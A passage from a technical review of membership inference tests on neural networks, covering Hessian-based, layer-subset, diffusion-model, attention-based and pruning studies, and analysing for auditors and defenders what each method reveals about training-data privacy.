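Suri and colleagues kept the Hessian of even the small Purchase-100 network in ordinary memory, because its roughly 500 million entries did not fit on their graphics processor. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian would have 121 trillion entries and take up about 480 terabytes. Inversion time grows roughly with the cube of a matrix's width, so inverting this Hessian would take about 100 million times as long as inverting the Purchase-100 one.

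The conjugate gradient method approximates H⁻¹g without storing the Hessian. It repeatedly multiplies the Hessian by a vector, which takes only ordinary passes of data through the network. On Purchase-100 this gave almost the same AUC as the exact calculation (0.701), but it took 85 seconds per record. Based on the measured times, 1,000 records take about 46 minutes with the exact attack, just over three hours with LiRA, and nearly 24 hours with the approximation.

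Using only a subset of parameters helps the exact method most. For the ResNet-18, the Hessian for a tenth of the parameters would still take up about 5 terabytes, while the Hessian for 1% would take up about 48 gigabytes, which is manageable. An auditor who wants an exact Hessian for a network of this size therefore has to work with about 1% of its weights. Conjugate gradients would gain less, because every step still runs data through the whole network.

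### How much of the signal a subset keeps

A subset chosen from the weights alone cannot reveal more about membership than all the weights do. Anyone who has all the weights can select the same subset and run the same test, so the best test on the whole model is at least as good as the best test on the subset. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which states that processing data cannot add information to it. The result holds whether the auditor picks weights at random, picks the largest ones, or uses outside data to choose.

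The inequality compares only the best possible tests, so a particular test can do better on part of a model than on the whole model if the other weights mostly add noise or numerical error.

It also does not cover a subset chosen using the training data. Suppose a developer's pruning program keeps one weight only if a particular patient's record is in the training set. Anyone who sees whether that weight is zero learns whether the patient was a member, even if the remaining weights reveal nothing. Real pruning scores don't encode membership this directly, but many depend on the training data, and Kumar and colleagues' calculation shows how much information a mask can hold. If an auditor wants to know what the weights themselves reveal, the choice of subset should not depend on the training records.

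How much a subset loses depends on how the signal is distributed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has 10,000 weights that vary independently from one training run to the next, and that training on a certain record shifts each weight by 0.03 standard deviations in a direction the tester knows. A single weight gives an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance. If the tester sums all the weights, the shifts total 300 single-weight standard deviations, while the random variation grows only to 100 because independent errors partly cancel. The sum is therefore shifted by 3 of its own standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.98.

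| Weights read | Shift of the total, in standard deviations | AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 46% |
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 0.93 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.3% |

A membership test that uses half of the weights has almost the same AUC as one that uses all of them, but it finds only about a third as many members at a low false positive rate. With 1% of the weights, the test is not much better than guessing, and choosing the weights more carefully would not help because every weight carries the same amount of signal.

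Now suppose the same total signal sits in only 100 of the weights, each shifted by 0.3 standard deviations. Those 100 weights alone give an AUC of 0.98, so an auditor who can find them loses nothing by testing only that 1%. A random 1% would contain about one of them, and even an auditor who knew which one it was would get an AUC of only 0.58. Poor results from a random subset are therefore no evidence that the signal is spread out.

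Real weights may not vary independently, and then a subset can lose more or less than this. If two weights always vary together and a record shifts only one of them, each weight alone reveals little, but the difference between them shows the shift exactly. If two weights are copies of each other, either one contains all the information in the pair. Independence is still a reasonable starting point, because under Suri and colleagues' formula, weights trained at small learning rates vary evenly in all directions and so are roughly uncorrelated.

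### A smaller Hessian gives different answers

Even if a subset of the weights contains the signal, an auditor may not be able to extract it using the Hessian of those weights alone. The shift that a record causes in each weight is proportional to the corresponding entry of H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian of the whole model. Inverting the Hessian of only a few weights gives different values because it treats all the other weights as fixed.

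As an illustration, take an invented model with two parameters, a record whose gradient is (1, 1), and the Hessian

H = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

Finding H⁻¹g means solving 2a + b = 1 and a + b = 1. This gives a = 0 and b = 1, so dropping the record would move only the second parameter. An auditor who looks only at the first parameter has a Hessian with the single entry 2 and calculates 1/2 = 0.5, which predicts a shift in a parameter that dropping the record does not move. An auditor who looks only at the second parameter calculates 1/1 = 1, which is correct, but only because the first parameter does not move.

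The error comes from the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which measure how changing one parameter changes the gradient with respect to another. A formula can correct the error, but it requires inverting the Hessian of all the parameters the auditor left out. If the off-diagonal entries linking the subset to the rest are zero, no correction is needed.

Some tests ignore many of these entries to reduce computation. *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (2025) describes a test that uses an approximate Hessian to sample plausible weights around those of a trained model. It compares K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and simplifies the Hessian within it, with a version that keeps only the diagonal, and finds no significant difference between their results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the two-parameter model above, a diagonal Hessian would give (0.5, 1),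 the same error as cutting the Hessian to single parameters. The result is mildly encouraging for the auditor, but both versions are approximations, so comparing them does not show how much accuracy both lost. Both also used every parameter, so the reduction in computation came from simplifying the Hessian.

### Recent tests that come close to the shortcut

Research from 2025 and 2026 comes close to testing the auditor's shortcut. In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) ran the Inverse Hessian Attack on image models in which only a new final layer had been trained, on top of a frozen pretrained network. With 128 CIFAR-10 images per class, it found 2% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and LiRA found 12%. On PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images in two classes, LiRA also found more members when there were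 few images. With 16,384 images per class, however, LiRA found only 1% and the Inverse Hessian Attack found 5%, though its results varied a lot between runs.

The Hessian in these experiments covered only a small part of the network, but that was the only part trained on the members. The other layers were frozen, so they could not contain any information about the members. The results therefore show how well the attack works on a small trained layer, but not what an auditor loses by ignoring other trained weights.

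Golbari and colleagues avoid the Hessian. Their attack relies on a theoretical result that training tends to produce weights that are approximately a weighted sum of gradients from the training records. It searches for the coefficients on candidate records' gradients that best reproduce the model's weights, and treats records with large coefficients as members. It does this separately for blocks of about 150,000 parameters and combines the results, so it never needs a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter.

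The closest match is *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026), which uses self-influence in the last layer to predict which training records LiRA would identify most easily, without training reference models. It starts from linear regression, where a record's vulnerability can be worked out exactly. That vulnerability depends on the model's error on the record and on the record's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the record pulls the model towards itself.

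If a record has a leverage of 0.5 and the model's error on it is 1, the error would have been 2 if the model had been trained without the record. The squared loss would have been 4 instead of 1, a gap of 3. The self-influence formula estimates this gap as 1, and a refined version, which removes the record's own contribution to the Hessian, estimates it as 2. With a leverage of 0.01, the real gap is 0.0203 and both estimates are about 0.020. Both formulas therefore work well for ordinary records but underestimate the effect of the most unusual ones, although they can still rank those records near the top.

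For deep networks, Dorseuil and colleagues applied the formulas to the last layer only. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the 5% of members with the highest self-influence scores included 62% of the 1% of members that LiRA identified most reliably. Ranking by loss captured 54%, and a random choice would capture 5%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 35% for self-influence and 24% for loss. On a language model with only its last layer trained, ranking by loss did slightly better than ranking by self-influence.

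They also calculated self-influence for the whole network in two of their eight settings. It took 2.2 hours instead of 30 seconds on CIFAR-10, and its rankings were worse. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because self-influence is not the best possible test and its approximations are known to be unreliable in deep networks. The result is still useful to auditors, since a smaller but more accurate calculation can outperform a larger one.

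But the scores rank records that the auditor already knows to be members. A record can have high leverage because it is unusual, whether or not the model trained on it, so the last layer can reveal which records are at risk even if it contains no evidence that they were in the training set. Testing the shortcut would require running a Hessian-based membership test on part of a fully trained network and again on the whole network, and none of these studies did so.

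## Membership tests that read only some layers or gradients

Researchers have used membership tests that need no Hessian to compare part of a network with the whole. The entire network runs as usual, but the tester reads only some of its internal values, such as one layer's gradients or activations (the outputs of its neurons).

### Layer by layer in an image classifier

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) ran the most direct comparison in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*. Their target was a publicly available AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It had overfitted heavily, classifying 99% of its training images correctly but only 44% of new ones. They assumed that the tester already knew half of the training set, and trained a second network, the attack model, to distinguish those 25,000 members from 5,000 non-members. They then tested it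 on 5,000 other members and 5,000 other non-members, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The table gives the attack model's accuracy when it saw only one layer's activations, or only the gradients for one layer's weights.

| Layer | Accuracy from activations | Accuracy from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Second to last | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| Third to last | 72.9% | 73.5% |
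| Fourth to last | not tested | 72.6% |
| All of the above | 74.6% | 75.15% |

The last layer's activations are the network's output, so a black-box test would also reach 74.6% accuracy. Tests on later layers were more accurate than tests on earlier ones, but only by a few points. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to early layers extracting simple features that all images share, while later layers have more capacity and depend more on the particular training set. Combining the gradients and activations of every layer raised the accuracy to only 75.18%.

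The layer-by-layer figures come only from AlexNet, the network where reading gradients helped least. Reading gradients raised the accuracy from 67.7% to 74.3% on a DenseNet and from 67.6% to 73.4% on a network for Purchase-100. An auditor could apparently read only the last layer of AlexNet, but the figures don't show whether that would have been enough in the networks where white-box access mattered more.

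The last layer's gradient also depends on the rest of the network. For a weight that connects neuron j in the second-to-last layer to class k, the gradient is

(pₖ − yₖ) · hⱼ,

where pₖ is the probability the network gives to class k, yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and hⱼ is the neuron's activation. Suppose the activation is 2. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.60, the gradient for that class is −0.8, and if it gives 0.99, the gradient is −0.02. The earlier layers produce the activations and so largely determine the probabilities. A tiny gradient in the last layer therefore shows that the network as a whole fits the image, whichever layer does the memorising. This is how the result fits with Feldman and Zhang's, who found almost no memorisation when they retrained only the last layer.

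Accuracy is also a weak measure of a membership test. Nasr and colleagues found that members tend to have smaller gradients, and Golbari and colleagues later tested gradient size alone as a white-box baseline. On CIFAR-100 it had an AUC of 0.93, close to LiRA's 0.96. But at a false positive rate of 0.01%, it identified 0.10% of members and LiRA identified 7.90%, even though LiRA's reference models were trained with the wrong settings. Two layers that give similar accuracies could differ just as much in how many members they identify with near certainty.

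Golbari and colleagues' attack computes a separate score for each block, which holds a little over 1% of a ResNet-18's parameters. They report that averaging the scores from all the blocks improves the results, because a non-member may get a high score in one block by accident but rarely does in many. An auditor who read only one block would lose that protection against false positives.

### Neurons and how the network uses them

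*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis* found that, in five networks, membership tests that read the activations of every layer never beat tests that read only the output by more than 0.4 percentage points. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reports a similar result for the activations of fully connected layers. Even on ImageNet, where the test did best, it was not much better than guessing and wrongly flagged many non-members.

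Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, argue that the way a network uses its features gives evidence of whether an example was in its training data. One of their examples is a face recogniser whose training data included a photograph of Tony Blair in front of a distinctive pink background. A black-box tester would see the same correct answer for this photograph and three new ones of him, but the network relied mostly on his face in the new photographs and on the background in the training photograph.

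Their test estimates from the weights how common a feature is in the training data and compares this with how common it is in general. Suppose a person wears sunglasses in 10% of all photographs but in 30% of the training photographs, and the network has learned to treat sunglasses as a sign of that person. A photograph with sunglasses is three times as likely among members as among non-members, so seeing sunglasses raises a 50% chance of membership to 75%. The tester adds up such evidence over many features. Unlike the AlexNet experiment, this requires no known members, only similar data from elsewhere.

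The features in this test can come from one internal layer, but the tester also needs to know how later layers use them. A tester who reads a layer's activations without the weights that follow it can miss the membership signal.

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, selected individual neurons within layers. They trained a shadow model on separate data, ranked the neurons in each layer by how differently they responded to members and non-members, and kept the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. They tried five ranking methods, including a t-test and a random forest. In a ResNet trained on photographs of faces, the top 20% of neurons in the second-to-last layer separated members from non-members more clearly than the whole layer did.

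The other neurons presumably added mostly noise. Li and colleagues report gains of 3% to 26% over an earlier white-box attack on three image datasets, but their final attack also combines several attack models, so these gains do not isolate the effect of choosing neurons. Neurons chosen on a shadow model also may not be the right ones in the target model, because the same feature can be represented by different neurons there.

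### Face recognition without a final output

Face recognition systems must recognise people who were not in the training data, so developers usually drop the classification layer after training. The remaining network turns a face into a list of numbers called an embedding, so the tester has no class probabilities or loss to read. DeAlcala and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers on activation maps, the grids of activations inside the network. According to *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026), their Membership Inference Test identified members with up to 90% accuracy on three large ResNet-100 models.

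This is consistent with the finding that internal activations add nothing to a test that already uses the model's output. In AlexNet, activations from the second-to-last layer also gave a useful test, with 74.1% accuracy, but the output already contained the same evidence. With the classification layer gone, that evidence may be available only inside the network.

The choice of non-members could also explain a difference between layers. Collections of photographs differ in lighting, cropping and compression, which the earliest layers of an image network can detect. If members came from one collection and non-members from another, early layers could separate them without any memorisation, and would look more informative about membership than they are. CIFAR-100 avoids most of this problem because its training and test images come from the same collection.

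*Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* (2024) describes a test that reads a very small set of stored numbers, the running means in some batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale activations, and each running mean records a channel's average activation during training. The tester extracts matching features from a face and its mirror image, feeds each to a simple classifier along with the stored means, and averages the two results. Because each running mean covers many training faces, it probably reveals more about the training collection as a whole than about any single photograph in it.

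### Compressing the gradients of diffusion models

Reading whole gradients is impractical for large image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images at many noise levels, called timesteps. There are usually 1,000 timesteps, and each gives a separate loss and gradient. One of the models tested in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has about 114 million parameters, so its gradients across 1,000 timesteps contain about 114 billion numbers per image.

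They reduced the gradient data in three ways before passing it to an attack model. They used ten timesteps instead of 1,000, replaced each layer's gradient with a single number measuring its size, and averaged over the ten timesteps. They compared three ways of choosing the timesteps, using a model trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Choice of timesteps | AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | Time in seconds |
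|---|---|---|---|
| Around the most revealing one | 0.992 | 31.1% | 21,587 |
| Evenly spaced | 0.981 | 30.4% | 2,398 |
| At random intervals | 0.882 | 5.3% | 2,422 |

Finding the most revealing timestep requires a search, which made that method nine times slower for almost no gain. Random intervals were as fast as even spacing but missed most of the members at the low false positive rate. On Imagen, a text-to-image model, accuracy rose from 78.1% with one timestep to 99.4% with ten.

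Averaging the ten losses before computing the gradient requires only one backward pass, while averaging the ten gradients requires ten. The table compares both methods with an attack model that uses only the losses, showing the share of members each finds at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training data | Losses only | One backward pass | Ten backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 82.9% | 58.6% |
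| ImageNet | 0.4% | 93.7% | 74.3% |
| MS COCO (Imagen) | 1.1% | 62.7% | 97.6% |

The single backward pass cut the time for Imagen from nearly six hours to less than two. It found more members on two of the three data sets, but over a third fewer on Imagen. Pang and colleagues did not measure what they lost by reducing each layer's gradient to one number, because they considered an attack model that reads the full gradient impractical and likely to overfit.

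They then added layers one by one from the top of the network. The share of members found at the low false positive rate rose and peaked with the top 80% of layers, so the bottom fifth was unnecessary but most of the others contributed. This is less favourable for the auditor than the AlexNet result, where one layer was almost as good as all of them. Compression may explain some of the difference, because this test reduces each layer to a single number and so needs many layers, whereas the attack model for AlexNet saw all of a layer's gradients.

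The near-perfect results also depend on overfitting. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models were each trained on only 8,000 images for 400 passes over the data. When Pang and colleagues randomly flipped the training images, the AUC of the version of the test that uses one backward pass fell from 0.999 to 0.874 on CIFAR-10. With RandAugment, which distorts the images more heavily, it fell to 0.518, close to random guessing.

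### Reconstructing an image from chosen weights

Shamsabadi, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Mnemonist*, used the weights themselves. Their tester tries to reconstruct a training image, which is harder than detecting its membership, but the tester already knows every other training image and the network's initial weights. The tester trains 40,000 shadow models, each on the 10,000 known images plus one different public image, and then trains a reconstruction network to produce the public image from the shadow model's weights. Finally, the tester applies the reconstruction network to the real model's weights to estimate the unknown image.

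The attack worked well on networks with smooth activation functions but poorly on networks with ReLU, a common function that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. The difference comes from how images update the weights of first-layer neurons. An image changes a neuron's incoming weights in proportion to the image itself, so the weights can store a faint copy of it. But if the image gives a ReLU neuron a negative input, the gradient is zero and the image doesn't change that neuron's incoming weights at that training step. For a CIFAR-10 image, this affects all 3,072 of the neuron's incoming weights, one for each colour value of each pixel.

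Mnemonist looks for the neurons whose weights hold useful copies. It makes many altered versions of the trained network, each with the incoming weights of a random selection of neurons rewound to their initial values. It then measures the reconstruction network's error on each version and fits a linear regression to estimate how much each neuron raises or lowers that error. In networks trained for a single step, where the true answer is easy to check, a neuron that had stored more than 90% of the test images scored −0.03, meaning it reduced the error, while one that had stored fewer than 25% scored +0.01.

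Shamsabadi and colleagues then trained a new reconstruction network using only the weights that helped. The table gives the reconstruction error in four runs. When the error is below about 0.15, a person can confidently match the reconstruction to the original.

| Weights used | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.204 | 0.271 | 0.091 | 0.132 |
| Chosen by Mnemonist | 0.174 | 0.239 | 0.073 | 0.116 |

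Using only the chosen weights gave an error 12% to 20% lower than using all of them. But choosing weights did not move the average across 0.15 in any run, since two runs were already below it and the other two stayed above it. The reconstruction network learned better without uninformative inputs.

This is the clearest case of a sufficient subset found by reading weights, and a mechanism explains why some weights are useless. But the networks had only four layers of ten neurons and trained for 40 steps. With longer training and more neurons, an image has more chances to leave a trace in any given weight, so the useless share could shrink.

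### Attention patterns in language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads determine how much weight each token gives to the others. Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, used these weights as evidence of membership. They measured how much the weights change from one layer to the next and when the tester drops tokens, replaces them or puts unrelated text in front. A small classifier then learned from labelled examples to separate members from non-members.

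Zaree and colleagues used biomedical papers to test which of the 24 layers of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, carry the membership signal. Each layer gave a useful test on its own, groups of neighbouring layers did better, and all 24 together did best. They concluded that memorisation is spread across the layers. However, LUMIA, a 2025 method that trains a simple classifier on each layer's internal state, often found stronger signals in deeper layers, according to *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026).

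Both conclusions require that the classifier detects membership and not some other difference between the texts. Attention patterns depend on the text as well as the model, so a classifier trained on them could learn to distinguish older writing from newer, or one style from another. WikiMIA, one of the two benchmarks for AttenMIA, uses Wikipedia text about events after the models' training as non-members, so members and non-members differ in date.

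AttenMIA had an AUC of 0.98 for Pythia-6.9B on WikiMIA passages of 32 tokens, but 0.73 for the same model on the Wikipedia part of MIMIR, a benchmark that takes members and non-members from the same sources. Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, gave an AUC of 0.64 on both. If members were harder to detect in general in MIMIR, the perplexity test should have done worse there too. The lengths of the passages may account for some of the gap, but a difference in the texts more likely explains most of it.

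On other parts of MIMIR, AttenMIA's scores were much higher, reaching 0.99 or 1.0 on computer code and mathematics. They were about the same for models of 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. A useful control would be a classifier trained only on the text. If it also scored close to 1.0, AttenMIA's high scores would not be evidence that attention patterns reveal membership. Most of the comparison tests cannot serve as this control, because they are scores based on the model's outputs and do not learn from labelled examples.

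### Nudging a language model away from a record

Ranjan and colleagues' G-Drift test reads only the last layer's internal state and the output, but it changes the whole model. The tester takes one small training step that makes the model worse at a particular question and answer. Before and after the step, the test measures the loss, the raw score of the correct answer and the position of the internal state along a random direction. It uses these six numbers and a seventh, the distance the internal state moved.

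One study fine-tuned three language models, of about 1 to 4 billion parameters, on 500 question-and-answer pairs from each of three collections, and used another 500 as non-members. Its membership test had an AUC between 0.90 and 0.9998, while a test based on perplexity reached at most 0.62. But each collection's test set had only 200 records, half of them non-members, so a single false alarm means a false positive rate of 1%.

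The backward step added little. For the Llama model on WikiMIA, the AUC was 0.960 with all seven numbers and 0.950 with only the three from before the step. The explanation for the step is also unsettled, because the paper's abstract describes smaller drift for members and its introduction describes stronger drift. In the measurements, members' internal states moved slightly further overall but less along the random direction.

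The choice of non-members is a more serious problem. Ranjan and colleagues point out that earlier tests on language models often performed near chance once researchers removed date differences between members and non-members. They describe their own two groups as coming from the same distribution, but their non-members are either facts from after the model's training or questions with plausible wrong answers. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France will give "Lyon" a high loss whether or not either pair was in the fine-tuning data. The test may therefore partly detect whether an answer is true or recent. Running it on the same models before fine-tuning would help to settle this, because no pair has been used for fine-tuning yet and the AUC should be close to 0.5.

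### Why one layer can be enough for a test

The image experiments have fewer problems of this kind. In AlexNet, the gradients from each of the last four layers alone gave an accuracy of between 72.6% and 75.1%. If the layers had provided independent evidence, with normally distributed scores, combining all four would have given an accuracy of about 90%. Combining them actually gave 75.15%, so their evidence mostly overlapped.

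Some overlap between layers' gradients is inevitable, because backpropagation starts with the error at the output and works backwards, so the same error enters every layer's gradient. For this particular test, an auditor can use only the last layer's gradient and lose almost nothing. This also saves computation, because the auditor can calculate that gradient from the activations and the output without a backward pass through the rest of the network.

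The layers that added nothing here may still hold evidence that a gradient test cannot use. Gradients describe how the network would change if it trained on a record again, but they do not measure how far the record has already moved the weights. The Inverse Hessian Attack uses an estimate of that movement, and it detected members that LiRA tended to miss. An auditor who read only the last layer's weights would not find any such evidence in the other layers.

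## Membership tests on pruned networks

Membership tests on a pruned network differ from tests that read a single layer of an intact network because the deleted weights no longer affect the output. Most tests on pruned networks are black-box, and most follow the usual procedure of pruning and then fine-tuning.

### Leakage after fine-tuning

Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, attacked 255 pruned networks and compared them with the unpruned originals. They used four image datasets and three datasets of personal records, which covered hospital stays, shopping and location check-ins. One of their four pruning methods deletes the smallest individual weights, two delete whole filters with small weights, and the fourth, network slimming, deletes the channels with the smallest learned scaling factors. Each method removed between 50% and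 90% of the weights it applied to.

After pruning and fine-tuning, the networks' outputs differed more between members and non-members. When Yuan and Zhang removed 70% of the weights of a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test images widened in both average confidence and sensitivity. They measured sensitivity by adding a little random noise to an image ten times and averaging the change in the network's confidence relative to the size of the noise. For example, if noise of size 0.01 moves the confidence from 0.90 to 0.88, the sensitivity is 2.

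The SAMIA attack uses both confidence and sensitivity to test for membership. The tester trains five shadow networks on separate data, then prunes and fine-tunes them in the same way as the target. A small attack network learns from the shadow networks' values to distinguish members from non-members. It also receives the correct class, because the gaps between members and non-members differ a lot from class to class.

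Most pruned networks that stayed about as accurate as the original were easier to attack. The increase was most consistent at low sparsities. At high sparsities, the networks lost accuracy and the attack often weakened, although it usually still did better than on the original. Deleting individual weights and network slimming led to the most leakage. The tester did not need to know how the developer had pruned the network. When the shadow networks used randomly chosen pruning methods and sparsities, the attack lost less than 7% of its accuracy in ten of twelve settings, but 12% and 27% in the other two.

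Yuan and Zhang used SAMIA on the pruned networks but a simpler confidence threshold on the originals, so some of the measured increase in leakage may come from the stronger attack. The stronger attack probably does not explain the whole increase, because leakage still rose at 50% sparsity, where SAMIA did about as well as older attacks. They also ran each experiment only once and mostly reported attack accuracy instead of true positive rates at low false positive rates.

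Yuan and Zhang blame the fine-tuning. Suppose a network gives the correct class an average probability of 0.95 on training images and 0.85 on new ones, and that pruning lowers these to 0.70 and 0.66. Fine-tuning uses the same training images, so it might then raise their average to 0.98 but the average on new images only to 0.84. The network would be about as accurate as it was originally, but the gap between the two averages would have grown from 0.10 to 0.14.

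They also argue that a smaller number of weights has to memorise more to do the same work. That is harder to reconcile with Jin and colleagues' experiments, in which a pruned VGG-16 fitted randomly mislabelled images much less well than the full network.

Their defence, pair-based posterior balancing, changes only the fine-tuning. It pairs training images at random, sorts the predicted probabilities for each image from highest to lowest, and adds a penalty for the difference between the two sorted lists. The penalty is 0.39 for the lists (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), and zero for lists that match. This discourages the network from becoming much more confident about some training images than others. In most settings the defence reduced SAMIA to about chance level, with a small drop in test accuracy. It also reduced leakage, though less reliably, when the tester knew about the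 defence and trained shadow networks with it.

### Separating deletion from retraining

Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems*, deleted the weights closest to zero from networks trained on pictures of clothes, shopping records and location check-ins, and measured leakage after each step. Their attack flags a record as a member if the network's highest predicted probability is above a threshold.

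Deleting weights lowered the attack's accuracy along with the networks' training and test accuracy. When Duddu and colleagues retrained the remaining weights, the attack became more accurate than on the unpruned network. The attack weakened again only when pruning was so heavy that the networks could no longer fit their training data well.

Neither result shows where the original network stored its membership information. Deleting weights may have damaged the output so much that a black-box test could no longer detect membership, even if the remaining weights still held traces that a white-box test could find. The deleted weights were the smallest, which may not be the ones that leak most. The rise after retraining does not show that the remaining weights held the information all along, because retraining on all the members can change those weights again.

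Pruning a network and then fine-tuning it changes both the number of weights and the amount of training. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give an unpruned copy the same extra training. Suppose a membership attack is right 60% of the time on the original network and 66% on the pruned and fine-tuned one. If it is also right 66% of the time on the unpruned copy after extra training, pruning has added nothing to the leakage. If it is right 62% of the time on that copy, pruning accounts for four of the six percentage points.

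Neither Yuan and Zhang nor Duddu and colleagues ran this control. Jin and colleagues ran a similar one, but only for test accuracy.

### Pruning in several rounds

Iterative pruning, which alternates between deleting some weights and fine-tuning the rest, provides more evidence about retraining. In *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed 50% to 70% of the weights over five rounds. To remove 60%, each round has to delete about 17% of the remaining weights. Each round also included up to 21 passes over the training data, so the five rounds could add 105 passes, about as many as the 100 allowed for the original training.

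Shang and colleagues found that, at 60% sparsity, eight black-box attacks were all more accurate on iteratively pruned networks than on networks pruned once and fine-tuned once. The final networks were equally sparse, so the difference cannot come from the number of deleted weights, although it might come from which weights were deleted. They also found that LiRA identified more members the longer a model trained.

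Their CIFAR accuracies for attacks that train a classifier match a test set of 22,500 members and 8,250 non-members, on which always answering "member" would be right 73.17% of the time. Two of these attacks scored exactly 73.17% on a CIFAR-100 network whose test accuracy was 0.98%, no better than guessing among 100 classes. SAMIA's 80.19% on an iteratively pruned ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 is therefore seven points above the baseline, not the thirty it would be if the baseline were 50%. The LiRA results avoid this problem because they give the share of members found at a fixed false positive rate.

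Shang and colleagues designed defences, called WeMem, that limit how much fine-tuning reuses the most memorable records. To find those records, they divide the training data into four or five parts and train a network on each. A record's memorisation score is the probability that the network trained on its part gives to the correct label, minus the average probability from the other networks. This version of the leave-one-out score needs much less computation.

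One defence sorts the records in each class by memorisation score and fine-tunes on a window that moves along the list after each pass. Another penalises large weights more heavily when the network trains on records with high scores. A third combines the two. The table shows the results for iteratively pruned networks, with the share of members that LiRA found at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Data and network | Fine-tuning | Test accuracy | Members found |
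|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | usual | 90.5% | 14.0% |
| | sliding window, low scores first | 85.8% | 2.3% |
| | window and penalty, high scores first | 80.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | usual | 63.9% | 51.4% |
| | sliding window, low scores first | 59.1% | 16.0% |
| | window and penalty, high scores first | 53.1% | 2.7% |
| Location, two-layer network | usual | 65.1% | 48.3% |
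| | sliding window, low scores first | 64.3% | 20.0% |
| | window and penalty, high scores first | 62.4% | 6.9% |

The sliding window cut leakage sharply without changing the pruning method, which suggests that fine-tuning causes much of the leakage. On the image data it also lowered test accuracy by about five points, so some of the protection may come from a worse fit.

The order of the records matters because the window may not reach the end of the list. The narrowest window for CIFAR-10 holds 500 images per class and moves along by as few as 50 after each pass, so in 21 passes it covers the first 1,500 of the 2,250 images in each class. If the images with low scores come first, fine-tuning never uses the most memorable third, and LiRA finds 2.3% of members, compared with 7.1% if the images with high scores come first. The most memorable third was still part of the original training, so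 the low leakage suggests that pruning and fine-tuning on other images removed most of its visible traces from the output.

### Claims that pruning protects privacy

The earlier paper *Against Membership Inference Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion and proposed pruning as a defence. Its method prunes the network during training at a range of sparsities and keeps the sparsity at which a trained attack does worst. On a VGG-16 for CIFAR-100, it lowered the attack's accuracy from 67.6% to 58.6% and raised test accuracy from 64.8% to 66.9%. On a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, the attack's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 61.3% and test accuracy barely changed. MobileNetV2, which is already designed to be small, had less spare capacity. On CIFAR-100, its test accuracy fell from 64.1% to 57.7%, while the attack's accuracy fell by only 3.5 points.

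These results do not necessarily contradict Yuan and Zhang's. Wang and colleagues chose the sparsity to minimise leakage, whereas developers usually choose it for accuracy and speed. Wang's team also pruned during training, instead of pruning a finished network and then fine-tuning it. If pruning limits overfitting and extra training increases it, the net effect on leakage depends on how much of each the developer does.

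Wang and colleagues also proved that, for any given smaller network, a large enough random network contains a pruned subnetwork with almost the same outputs. This supports their claim about accuracy but not their claim that pruning reduces leakage. If the smaller network leaks membership, a subnetwork that copies its outputs leaks about as much. They base the leakage claim on the intuition that pruning prevents overfitting.

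*Privacy-preserving Learning via Deep Net Pruning* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2020) links pruning to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that changing one record has little effect on the probability of any output of a randomised procedure. When the guarantee covers a model's training set, it limits how well any membership test can work. Huang and colleagues instead applied it to the input of a single layer, because they were concerned that organisations sharing a network's internal activations might reveal the data they feed into it.

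Their theorem considers a wide, fully connected layer with small random weights. Deleting the smallest weights gives an output close to the full layer's output with random noise added, and this noisy output is differentially private with respect to the input. In simulations, the average difference between the two outputs was below 0.01 at every sparsity once the layer had 1,500 neurons. However, the simulations used a weak privacy setting, which allowed the guarantee to fail with a probability of up to about 10%.

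The theorem concerns the privacy of a record passed through the layer, so it does not show that pruning hides training data. It also assumes random weights, while membership information gets into the weights through training. Even for inputs, a function can be close to a private one without being private itself, because the small differences between them can reveal the input.

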